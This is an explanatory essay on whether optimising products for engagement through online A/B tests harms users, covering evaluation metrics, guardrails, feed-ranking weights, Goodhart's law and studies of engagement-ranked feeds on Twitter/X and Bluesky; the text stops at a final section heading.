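# Whether Optimising for Engagement Harms Users: Evidence from Online Experiments

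## How online experiments decide what users see

Search engines, social networks, video apps and online shops change their products constantly, and most of the large ones use experiments to decide which changes to keep. An online controlled experiment, or A/B test, randomly assigns users to versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Netflix and similar companies run thousands to tens of thousands of these tests a year, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a 2020 handbook by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, who then worked at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn.

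Companies very often judge online experiments by engagement metrics, which are counts of use such as clicks, comments, time spent, sessions or return visits. A change that raises the count tends to stay in the product. Companies have reason to work this way, since people usually return to things they find useful. But people also return to slot machines, and a company that keeps whatever raises use may end up with a product that leaves its users worse off. Whether this harm is inherent in the practice, common, or limited to certain conditions depends a good deal on how companies turn test results into a product.

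### From idea to release

In 2012 an employee at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening ad headlines by moving up the first line of text beneath them. The idea sat in a backlog for more than six months, until a developer noticed that it would be easy to code and tested it.

Such a test starts by randomly assigning each user to the existing version (the control) or the new one (the treatment). The system typically does this by running the user's identifier through a hash function, which turns it into what is in effect a random number that determines the version. The same identifier always yields the same number, so a user who comes back the next day sees the same version. Because only chance separates the groups, a difference too large for chance must come from the change. Comparisons without random assignment can easily mislead. *Introduction and Motivation* gives the example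 of Office 365, where customers who see more error messages cancel less often because heavy users see more errors and are also less likely to leave.

The service then logs what both groups do, and analysts check whether the difference in each metric is larger than chance would produce. The groups have to be large because most effects are tiny. *Weight Coding* (2026), which describes AI agents editing the internal parameters of Pinterest's recommender, tested each version on around ten million users for about a week.

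The new headlines in the Bing test raised revenue so much that within hours they set off an alarm meant to catch bugs. The 12% increase was real, and worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user, because a search engine can always raise revenue for a while by filling its pages with ads. Those measures did not significantly worsen in the test.

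Most ideas do much worse. Only a third of those Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, and at Bing and Google the share is 10–20% on some measures. This record is the handbook's best argument for testing, because it suggests that people who build products are poor judges of what will work. Without tests, a company falls back on the opinion of its highest-paid person. But a company that relies on tests instead of its own judgement has to trust the metric it measures them by.

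### The metric that picks the winner

The overall evaluation criterion (OEC) is the metric, or weighted set of metrics, that a company uses to choose an experiment's winner. It might be active days per user or, for a search engine, a blend of sessions, successful searches and ad revenue. It has to change measurably within the week or two that a test lasts, but also reflect something that matters over years. *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, a chapter by Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), describes the OEC as "believed to causally impact long-term objectives". The tutorial *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) defines it as a measure of user behaviour "assumed to correlate with the quality of the service".

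An A/B test can measure an increase in sessions per user to within a fraction of a percent, but it cannot show that the extra sessions benefited anyone. That benefit is an assumption, and the company needs other evidence for it. The long-term objectives are also the company's own, and they include users' interests only where those coincide with the company's.

The usual protection is a guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse for a change to be released, whatever else improves. Software crashes are a typical example. In practice, teams let the metric worsen by up to a set margin, as *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) explains. In its worked example, a team tries to increase minutes of music played, with minutes of podcasts as the guardrail, so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts. Both are engagement metrics, so this kind of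 guardrail protects one type of listening from another but does not measure whether users are glad of either.

The margin allowed on a guardrail metric also matters, because small losses can add up. *PASTO* (2021) reports a test on a social network with hundreds of millions of daily users, in which engineers tuned a feed for watch time and allowed likes and shares to fall by up to 2%. The best single setting raised watch time by 0.42% and cut likes by 1.67% and shares by 1.31%, both within the limit. A method that varied the settings at random raised all three, so the loss was avoidable. Ten successive releases that each cut likes by 1.67% would all pass, but together they would lower likes by about 15%. Some systems soften the guardrail further. *A/B Agent* (2026), an AI system that plans successive tests, scores each version by its gains on core metrics minus a penalty for guardrail losses,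 so a large enough gain can outweigh a loss in the score.

The criteria in the release rule also affect which changes reach users. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, noted that if Twitter counted partisan balance among its release criteria, perhaps on a par with policy violations, this could change which safety features it launched.

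To measure the cumulative effect of many changes, a company can keep a holdout group of users off them for months or years. Comparing this group with other users can show what fifty changes did together over a year, rather than what one change did in two weeks, so it can capture irritation or habits that take months to form. As with an ordinary test, the company learns only about the outcomes it compares, which may be limited to time spent.

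### Two uses of engagement data

As described above, companies use engagement data to choose between versions of a product. In a ranked feed, they also use it to train the model that orders the posts. Public argument about "the algorithm" often fails to distinguish between these two uses.

For training, the company feeds a model its logs of past behaviour until the model can predict how likely a given user is to click, like, reply to or report a given post. A separate formula then combines the predictions into a score:

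score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action, which is negative for unwelcome actions such as reporting a post. The service then sorts posts by score, which is called engagement-based ranking. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest scores around 2,000 candidate items this way at each request, and X says its own feed works the same way. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that X published in 2026, counts about sixty predictions, with weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report.

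Changing the weights can change the order of posts even when the predictions stay the same. In an invented example with two posts and two actions, a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking post B and a 3% chance of replying to it. If likes have a weight of 0.5 and replies a weight of 5, A scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and B scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17, so B comes first. If the reply weight is cut to 1, A scores 0.06 and B scores 0.05, so A comes first.

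(The weights are not exchange rates between actions. A claim went round that one report on X cancels 468 likes, which is 234 divided by 0.5. But the weights multiply predicted probabilities, and reports are so rare that their weight must be large to have any effect.)

Engineers can check a prediction against what users went on to do, but they can't check a weight this way. According to Zhou and colleagues, there is no "correct" setting, and the effects show up only in live use. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, tried to estimate these effects at Facebook with a simulator that replayed past sessions under new weights. Its results correlated with those of live tests but tended to exaggerate the effects, too much for the simulator to replace the tests. Teams therefore try out batches of weights on real users and keep the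 ones that raise a chosen metric without breaching limits on others. For the same reason, knowing a published weight is not enough to work out its effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* says that only Twitter could know how the boost for paying subscribers affected reach, and only if it had run the A/B test.

At Pinterest, Zhou and colleagues built a system that picks new weights for each request, and ran it for two weeks at several settings, each on 1% of home-feed traffic. A setting that favoured saves raised them by 2.26%, lowered views of related items by 0.21% and left successful sessions (those with at least one key positive action) roughly flat. Another setting raised saves by only 0.66%, but it also raised related views by 0.30% and successful sessions by 0.13%. Which setting is better depends on how much a save is worth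 relative to a successful session, and people have to judge that because the experiment can't measure it.

A fault in a feed can have several sources, each needing a different repair. The training data may skew the model. In *Weight Coding*, the agents' edits were aimed at all types of engagement, but the mix of data skewed them towards close-ups, where a user opens an item to look at it. Every version raised close-ups per view, while saves sometimes fell. In other cases, the predictions may be accurate but the weights wrong. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, blamed predicted replies for much of the feed's "ragebait" and said that boosting replies to friends' posts had cut it by an order of magnitude, as 404 Media reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He gave no data. The fault may also lie in the OEC: if it rewards the existing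 weights, the next round of tests will tend to restore them after they are changed. Weights also change often. Mick, a user who follows X's releases, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by December, in four steps.

### How small wins add up

*Introduction and Motivation* reports that most successful changes improve a key metric by between 0.1% and 2%. These small effects compound over many releases. Fifty releases of +0.2% each raise the metric by about 10.5% (1.002⁵⁰ ≈ 1.105). If each of the fifty also made the product 0.1% worse for its users in some respect that nobody measures, the product would end up about 5% worse (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951), although no single release did anything a reviewer would have noticed.

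The total gain is probably smaller than the sum of the announced wins, because some of the thousands of treatments win by luck and the same gain may be counted under two changes. Bing's relevance team, several hundred people who aim to improve a single metric by 2% a year, counts only the gain measured when a winning treatment is tested again. Still, 2% a year is a large change if the metric doesn't quite match what is good for users.

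Automation is speeding up this process. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that propose changes, write the code, run the A/B tests and judge the results, with guardrails and human review. In three weeks, three of these automated workers turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable releases and raised time in the app by 0.561%. At that rate, time in the app would rise by about 10% in a year, though Kuaishou has not reported such a gain and easy improvements tend to run out. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) uses agents to tune the ranking weights. Automation does not make a metric worse, but it means that optimising for a bad one can harm users sooner.

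### What "inherently harms" could mean

Whether the accumulated changes help or hurt comes down to a correlation. Let e be a change's effect on the engagement metric and v its effect on how well the product serves the user. If proposed changes average out at zero on both, and the relation between the two is roughly linear, then the expected effect on the user of a change with engagement effect e is

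E[v | e] = ρ · (σᵥ/σₑ) · e

where ρ is the correlation between the two effects across proposed changes and the sigmas are their standard deviations. When ρ is positive, picking changes that raise engagement helps users on average. When it is negative, the same procedure hurts them, and the better the company gets at testing, the faster it does so. A standard A/B test measures e and leaves v out, so it cannot reveal ρ.

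The claim that optimising for engagement inherently harms users can mean three things. The first is that harm follows necessarily, wherever anyone does it. One sound counterexample refutes that claim, at least for single changes, and *Introduction and Motivation* describes one. Microsoft blocked malware that was inserting junk ads into Bing's pages, in a test with 3.8 million potentially affected users. Sessions per user went up, people found useful links faster, and users are unlikely to have missed the ads. Anyone who still thinks harm is necessary has to argue that a programme which selects changes for engagement will eventually use up the ones that also help users and be left with harmful ones. Testing that argument requires long holdouts with measures of welfare, or at least a good argument about what remains once the beneficial changes have been made.

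The claim that optimising for engagement harms users can mean that it usually does. Single cases prove little either way about this. Testing it would require something like a fair sample of releases or services, with user outcomes measured by something other than use. Nobody outside the companies has such a sample, and the public cases are skewed because companies publish their successes, while failures emerge through leaks and lawsuits.

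The claim that optimising for engagement harms users can also mean that the harm depends on the metric, the guardrails, the type of product and the type of user. A comparison could test this by changing one of these conditions and holding the rest fixed, for example by running the same feed under two different overall evaluation criteria (OECs). If ρ changes sign between them, the choice of OEC is at fault, and a company can fix it.

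All three need a baseline. A ranked feed may be worse for a user than a reverse-chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) but better than last year's version, so whether it counts as harmful depends on which one it is compared with.

A claim of harm must also specify who is harmed. A feed can harm the person who uses it, through lost sleep, wasted money or regretted hours, or it can harm other people, as when someone who enjoys the service uses it to insult strangers. The claim about users concerns only the first kind of harm, but the two are easy to confuse, especially where politics is involved. A/B tests are poor at detecting harm to others because they work only if treating one group doesn't affect the other. If a new ranking makes treated users more abusive, their targets will be in both groups, in proportion to the groups' sizes. If the company then asks everyone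 how pleasant the service has been, the two groups' answers will be much the same.

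## Why engagement can rise while a product gets worse

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave the treatment group very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked useful compared with the results. Bing's executives had made share of all queries and revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so judging the experiment by short-term changes in those measures would have favoured the worse results.

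To see what had gone wrong, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to judge a test, because the experimenters set the size of each group. Queries per session is hard to interpret, because it may rise when people are struggling and fall when they give up. That leaves sessions per user, which Bing made a key part of its overall evaluation criterion (OEC), reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

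Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, which makes 20,000 queries. The search results then get worse, so sessions per user fall by 2% to 9.8 and queries per session rise by 12% to 2.24. Total queries rise by about 9.8% to 21,952. A team would release this change if it judged by total queries but reject it if it judged by sessions per user.

In practice the loss of sessions would probably be much smaller than 2%, and easier to miss. Kohavi, in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, puts the standard deviation of effects on sessions per user at about 0.25% across thousands of Bing tests, so a 2% change would most likely be an error in the data. More generally, *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that the more sensitive a short-term metric is, the worse it tends to detect changes in the long-term outcome it stands for. A team that wants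 answers within days therefore has a reason to choose a sensitive metric like queries per session.

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment on 2.2 million users of a large search engine, about half of whom were given an older, less accurate ranking for 47 days. Queries per session rose by more than 2% on the first day. Sessions per user also seemed to rise for three days, so a test stopped then would have favoured the worse ranking on both metrics. Sessions per user then drifted down, but the fall took almost two weeks to become clearly larger than chance. Over the whole test, people with the worse ranking were active on 0.335% fewer days.

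The average effect was small partly because many users never ran into a bad result. Song and colleagues also looked at about 5,000 people in each group who, after the third week, made at least one search that the old ranking handled badly. In the treatment group, these people's sessions fell by about 5% within days, and the drop reached as much as 20%. Their queries rose for about a week before dropping below the control group's. They also began to use the engine for easier tasks, with searches for a particular site, such as Facebook, rising from about 40% of their queries to as much as 64%. But people with the worse ranking were no more likely to abandon the engine altogether.

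Some engagement metrics for search rise when results get worse because they measure how much effort users put in. These users at least know that the search is going badly, whereas someone watching short videos may feel no difficulty and only think afterwards that the hour was wasted.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) present a mathematical model of a platform that tries to make users happy but can see only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

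Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and consumes items such as posts or videos one after another. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
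- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average; call this number A. After that the user gains nothing more, but stays for as long as each item hooks the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average; call this number B. This gives

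session length = A + B

benefit to the user = (v − W) × A − W × B

The reflective self can work out the expected benefit in advance, and if it is negative, the user doesn't visit at all.

If v and W stay fixed, a change that adds both wanted and unwanted items always lengthens the session, but it lowers the benefit if it adds more than (v − W)/W unwanted items for each wanted one. When v is 3 and W is 1, the limit is two unwanted items for each wanted one. If v is only 1.2 and W is still 1, the limit falls to one unwanted item for every five wanted ones. Relying on engagement is therefore riskier for a service that is only slightly better than what else its users could be doing.

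If v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.5 and p = 0, the user looks at two items, wants both, and gets a benefit of 4. A change that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, raising q to 2/3, lengthens the session to three items and raises the benefit to 6. A change that instead makes the items more moreish, raising p to 0.5, also lengthens the session to three items but lowers the benefit to 3. An A/B test on session length would show a 50% increase in both cases.

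The company could keep making the content more moreish. At p = 0.75 the session lasts five items and the benefit is 1. At p = 0.8 it lasts six items and the benefit is zero, and just beyond that point the user quits. Until then, every test looks like a success because sessions keep getting longer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes in their model, sessions are always longest at the point where the user's benefit is zero.

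More often, the same features probably make content both moreish and enjoyable. Suppose v = 3 + p and the other values stay as before. The benefit rises from 4 to about 4.17 at p = 0.29, then falls to zero at about p = 0.85, where sessions are longest. A company that started at p = 0 and asked users about its first few releases would correctly find that longer sessions went with happier users. It would go wrong if it then relied on session length alone.

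Session length can also be misleading when users have no impulsive self. Content can keep people for longer while giving them less per item, as when a service offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If the number of wanted items doubles from two to four while v drops from 3 to 1.75, the benefit falls from 4 to 3. The Bing bug was similar, since users made more searches and got less from each. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the content that maximises session length is worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer at a lower value per item.

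They also prove that maximising session length is nearly optimal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, v always lies between 2.9 and 3.1, and the best session for the user has two items, then the user loses at most about 0.56 out of a possible benefit of around 4. Whether engagement is a good target therefore depends on the range of content and designs available to the company, and session lengths alone can't reveal that range.

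The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the right measure of users' welfare, and a reader who thinks an idle evening needs no justification may not accept that. It also assumes that users predict their own behaviour correctly. Because they stay away whenever a visit would do them more harm than good, the service never leaves them worse off on average than they would be without it, but they miss out on the better version that the company could have built.

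### When harder selection backfires

People often explain failures like the Bing bug by Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 while discussing monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Harry Shum, who ran research and development at Bing, raised a similar concern in his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's post *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing*. He wrote that no perfect measure of satisfaction exists, and that the choice of substitute strongly affects the results once the machine-learning systems are powerful enough.

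The law is too strong if taken literally. If the relation between engagement and benefit is linear and positive, as in the formula in the previous section, a change with twice the effect on engagement brings twice the expected benefit, however strictly the company selects. Selection can backfire only if the gap between the metric and the goal has a particular shape.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the gap between the metric and the goal. They keep only the options with the highest M and examine what happens to G as that top fraction shrinks. If the goal and the gap both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), very large gaps are so rare that the top options still tend to be good. Among the selected options, the correlation between M and G shrinks towards zero,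 but very slowly, and G keeps improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case and show that it persists even when the goal and the gap are correlated, provided that the goal varies more than the gap.

The result changes if the gap follows a power law, which makes extreme values far more common, and the goal has an upper limit, since a product can only be so good. The options with the highest M are then mostly those with enormous gaps, so as selection gets stricter, the average G rises at first and then falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough limit, that selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between metric and goal. For a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the gap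 is normal and the correlation is still 0.99, their approximation allows selection down to about the top one in fifty billion.

Companies may well select more strictly than 14%, since only 10–20% of ideas at Bing and Google succeed on some measures. Real engagement metrics are also unlikely to have a correlation of 0.99 with what is good for users. But if the goal has an even heavier tail than the gap, the highest scorers are mostly excellent products, and the metric becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimisation going from useful to useless to harmful as the gap's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

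If the gap between engagement and user benefit is independent of user benefit, extreme selection for engagement only brings the average benefit back to what it would be if the company chose changes at random. The company has wasted its effort, but the product is no worse than it would have been without testing. Selection makes the product worse only if the largest gaps occur among the changes that are worst for users. Suppose a company considers 1,000 changes. The ten that raise engagement most each reduce user benefit by one unit, and the next 90 each increase it by one unit. Releasing the top 100 increases benefit by an average of 0.8 units per change, but releasing only the top ten reduces it by one unit per change.

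In the model of the two selves, if the possible designs are spread evenly between p = 0 and p = 1, the probability that a design produces more than b unwanted items is 1/(1 + b), a power law. This heavy tail is dangerous because each unwanted item makes the user worse off, so the longest sessions come from the designs that do the most damage. The tail is cut off only because users leave when the benefit reaches zero.

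El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender whose users come to like whatever it shows them. They drew 100,000 versions that differed in how quickly they adjusted to feedback, and scored each with a metric that underestimated how easily exposure changes tastes. The metric was strongly correlated with the goal, at 0.8. Yet the version with the best metric scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this toy example as compelling evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in real applications.

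The Bing bug at least shows that an extreme result can come from a broken product. Kohavi advises experimenters to follow Twyman's law, which holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. An alarm like the one that Bing's longer ad headlines set off catches some extreme results, but only when the change is sudden. A company that moved from p = 0 to p = 0.8 in fifty small releases might never set it off.

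### The case for trusting what users do

The usual defence of engagement metrics is that people give up time on other services, time with friends or sleep to use a product. Someone who opens an app every day for a year has made that choice hundreds of times, knowing what the earlier visits were like. According to this revealed preference argument, the burden of proof is on anyone who says that these people don't really want what they keep choosing, because critics know much less about users' lives than the users do.

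Kohavi and colleagues compare the gains from the Bing bug to those of a shop that raises its prices, which takes more money at first but loses customers to competitors over time. On this view, a company that optimises the wrong metric eventually loses users too, so competition gives it a strong reason to find a better metric.

Surveying users instead of measuring engagement has problems too. Surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, so they may miss the small effects that most releases have. The people who answer may differ from those who don't. They may also describe the habits they would like to have, saying they want documentaries when they enjoy quiz shows more. Even if people reported regret honestly, minimising it would be a poor goal, because a person who never opens the app has nothing to regret. In the example where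 moreish content was also more enjoyable, the best design for the user still led to about 0.4 unwanted items per session.

These are good reasons not to dismiss engagement data, but some kinds of engagement are better evidence than others. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, while the impulsive self helps to decide how long the visit lasts. Return visits should therefore be better evidence of benefit than session length, which supports Bing's choice of sessions per user as a metric. However, Kleinberg and colleagues note that a video embedded on another site can start a session that the reflective self never chose.

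Average session length can also rise while users leave. Take the earlier values (v = 3 and q = 0.5), and suppose that half the users have W = 1 and the other half, who have better things to do, have W = 2. When p is zero, everyone visits and looks at two items. If p rises to 0.6, the users with W = 2 stop visiting and the rest look at 3.5 items each. Session length among visitors rises by 75%, but total viewing across the original users falls by 12.5%. A team that averages only over visitors would count this change as an improvement, even though it drove away half the users.

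### How far competition protects users

The defence should hold best where people can judge quality quickly and switch easily, and search comes close to this. Someone looking for a website knows within seconds whether the engine has found it, and can switch to a rival engine in moments for free. The users whom Song and colleagues exposed to bad results responded within days by searching less often.

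But few people seem to leave. In 2020 Google lowered the quality of its results for about three months, by roughly twice as much as removing Wikipedia would have. The US government's antitrust case against the company revealed that search revenue fell by only 0.66–0.99%. A Google witness said that much larger cuts in quality might reduce revenue disproportionately more. The court's later *Memorandum Opinion* restates its finding that Google had maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive distribution agreements.

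A field experiment by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, helps explain why people stay with a product. Making users actively choose a search engine barely raised Bing's market share. But when the researchers paid Google users to try Bing, those users came to think better of it, and many preferred to keep using it. When the researchers changed Google users' default to Bing, many didn't switch back, which the researchers attribute partly to inattention. According to their summary in ProMarket, Google is the better engine, but people overestimate how much better it is.

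These results count against simple surveys as well as simple behavioural data, because people who had never tried Bing would have given a confident and mistaken answer about it. They also weaken the revealed preference argument, since some people stay with whichever engine they are given, and their use can't reveal which one they prefer. The argument still has some force, because Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing the obstacles to switching would double Bing's share, and that share is so small that most people would still use Google. Competition seems to reward large differences in quality that users have experienced for themselves. It protects users much less against a loss of a fraction of a percent, the size of effect that most A/B tests deal with.

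Most other services are further from the ideal case than search is. Readers can tell at once when a link has led to the wrong website, but not when a health article is inaccurate. If people return to a product partly out of habit, their visits are weaker evidence that they are satisfied. People may stay on a social network because their friends are there, even if they would all rather leave together. Some harms, such as irritation that builds up from too many ads, may affect behaviour only after the test has ended and the company has released the change.

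## Whether engagement-ranked feeds select divisive content

Social feeds are the standard example of a product that gains use by making its users worse off. The usual explanation is that quarrels attract comments and the formula ranks posts with more comments higher, so the feed fills up with quarrels. Hostile posts may also appear because users follow hostile accounts, or because people write such posts regardless of the ranking or write more of them once they notice what spreads. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* linked hostility towards the other political side to higher engagement on two of the largest platforms, but its data were correlational and left the algorithms' role unclear.

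Comparing a ranked feed with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows only followed accounts, helps separate these causes. If a person's ranked feed is more hostile than their chronological one, their choice of accounts to follow can't explain the difference. Milli, Carroll and colleagues made this comparison on Twitter, now X, without the company's help in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the data in February 2023, and *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2025.

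The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while an overlay hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said whether it was political, what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If it was political, they also said whether its author was hostile to the opposing side, and how they felt about each side after reading it.

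Tweets in the ranked feeds expressed more anger than those in the chronological feeds, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much an outcome varies, here among tweets in the chronological feed), and more out-group animosity, by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets, 46% of those in the ranked feeds were hostile to the other side, compared with 38% in the chronological feeds. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about the other side by 0.17 SD and better about their own by 0.08 SD. The other side wrote 16% of the political tweets in the ranked feeds, compared with 11% in the chronological feeds, so people were not in a bubble.

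Milli and colleagues found that ranked tweets left readers feeling angrier (0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier (0.12 SD). The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because Twitter tests whether its rankings keep people coming back.

Participants said they wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 SD, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed, so the ranking raised use while showing people political tweets they said they wanted less. A company that surveyed its users about the feed as a whole would have missed the drop for political tweets, because the average rating went up.

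The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and leaned more Democratic (56%, against 43% of Twitter users in a national election survey). Answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is also unlike scrolling, where people skip most posts and perhaps only one or two make an impression. The measured effect is probably too small, because ranking also influences the chronological feed. People follow accounts they found through the ranked feed, and authors who write for the ranked feed appear in both. If ranking has made both feeds more hostile over the years, comparing them on a single day misses that increase.

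A more recent audit of X, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), found a similar tilt using AI agents instead of people. The researchers ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. An agent controlled each account according to one of 14 personas, which the researchers built from census data and a survey of political types. For each post, the agent decided whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or move on. The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarizing and political content than the chronological feed, and more right-leaning content for both left- and right-leaning agents. For right-leaning agents, it also contained less left-leaning content. Because the agents followed fixed descriptions, the researchers knew each account's politics before X could influence its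 behaviour. They could not learn whether people would have been glad to see the posts.

### What readers would have picked

A defender of ranking could reply that people like angry politics but can't ask for it, since they can follow an account but can't follow only its angriest tweets. Milli and colleagues tested this by building a third feed from the survey answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want it. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

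When readers could choose tweet by tweet, the tweets they chose were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones Twitter had picked. So Twitter's ranking had added hostility beyond what readers asked for. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

Suppose a Democrat's twenty tweets include three that attack Democrats and three that attack Republicans. If the reader turns down the attacks on Democrats and accepts the attacks on Republicans, the number of hostile tweets falls by half, but every remaining one is aimed at Republicans. The reader has a more pleasant feed, and Republicans gain nothing from the change. In the study, the new feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side, and it did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made people feel about either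 side. (Agan and colleagues had found the opposite on Facebook for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism towards people's own group. People may be more willing to stand by a political bias when someone asks them about it.)

This favouritism may be avoidable. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie, and Milli and colleagues found that breaking ties in favour of the less hostile tweet greatly reduced hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side. The pool of tweets was also very small, and about half of it came from Twitter's own ranking, so it may have contained few of the civil tweets from opponents that readers might have welcomed.

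Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They labelled the values expressed in posts from the feeds of 715 American X users and compared them with the values those users professed. They attribute the mismatch they found to engagement itself, which they regard as at best an indirect proxy for what people say they value.

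### Whose engagement counts

In a ranked feed, a post's popularity with some users helps bring it to others. So it is only partly true that the people who engage with a post are the people who go on to see more of it, as the revealed preference argument from the previous section assumes.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a field experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One was reverse-chronological. Another imitated the engagement-based ranking of X and Facebook, and it increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Yet Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*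 (2026) reports that hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic or moralised posts. Brady's explanation is that small groups at the fringes of the network do most of the posting and reacting, and a ranking that counts reactions shows their posts to everyone else.

Bluesky's users lean left, and Brady's team wrote the engagement-based ranking themselves, so the percentages may not carry over to a commercial feed. But because the team wrote the ranking, they knew exactly how it worked.

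In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) set out the mechanism in a small model. Users see a ranked list of news articles, click on one and may then "highlight" it, which represents a like or a share. Each click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a highlight adds a further η. A second parameter, λ, controls personalisation and ranges from 0, where everyone sees the same list, to 1, where users on the left, centre and right each see a list based only on their own group's behaviour.

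In an invented example, a moderate article gets 100 clicks and 2 highlights, and an extreme one gets 40 clicks and 6 highlights. On clicks alone, the moderate article leads 100 to 40. With η = 100, each highlight adds as much to the score as 100 clicks, so the extreme article leads 640 to 300. Readers click more on articles near the top, so the extreme article then gains clicks from people who would otherwise have chosen the moderate one, and its lead grows.

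This happens only if people with extreme views highlight more, and an experiment with human participants confirmed that they do. Personalisation makes things worse because it groups the moderate left with the extreme left, whose highlights then dominate the list without readers in the centre and on the right to offset them. D'Ignazi and colleagues ran a further experiment that compared a neutral list (η and λ both zero) with one that was strongly personalised and strongly rewarded highlights. As the model predicted, the second list led people to click on more extreme articles and moved left and right further apart. The experiment changed both settings together, so only the simulations show what each does alone. It also measured what people read, which may not affect what they believe.

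### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

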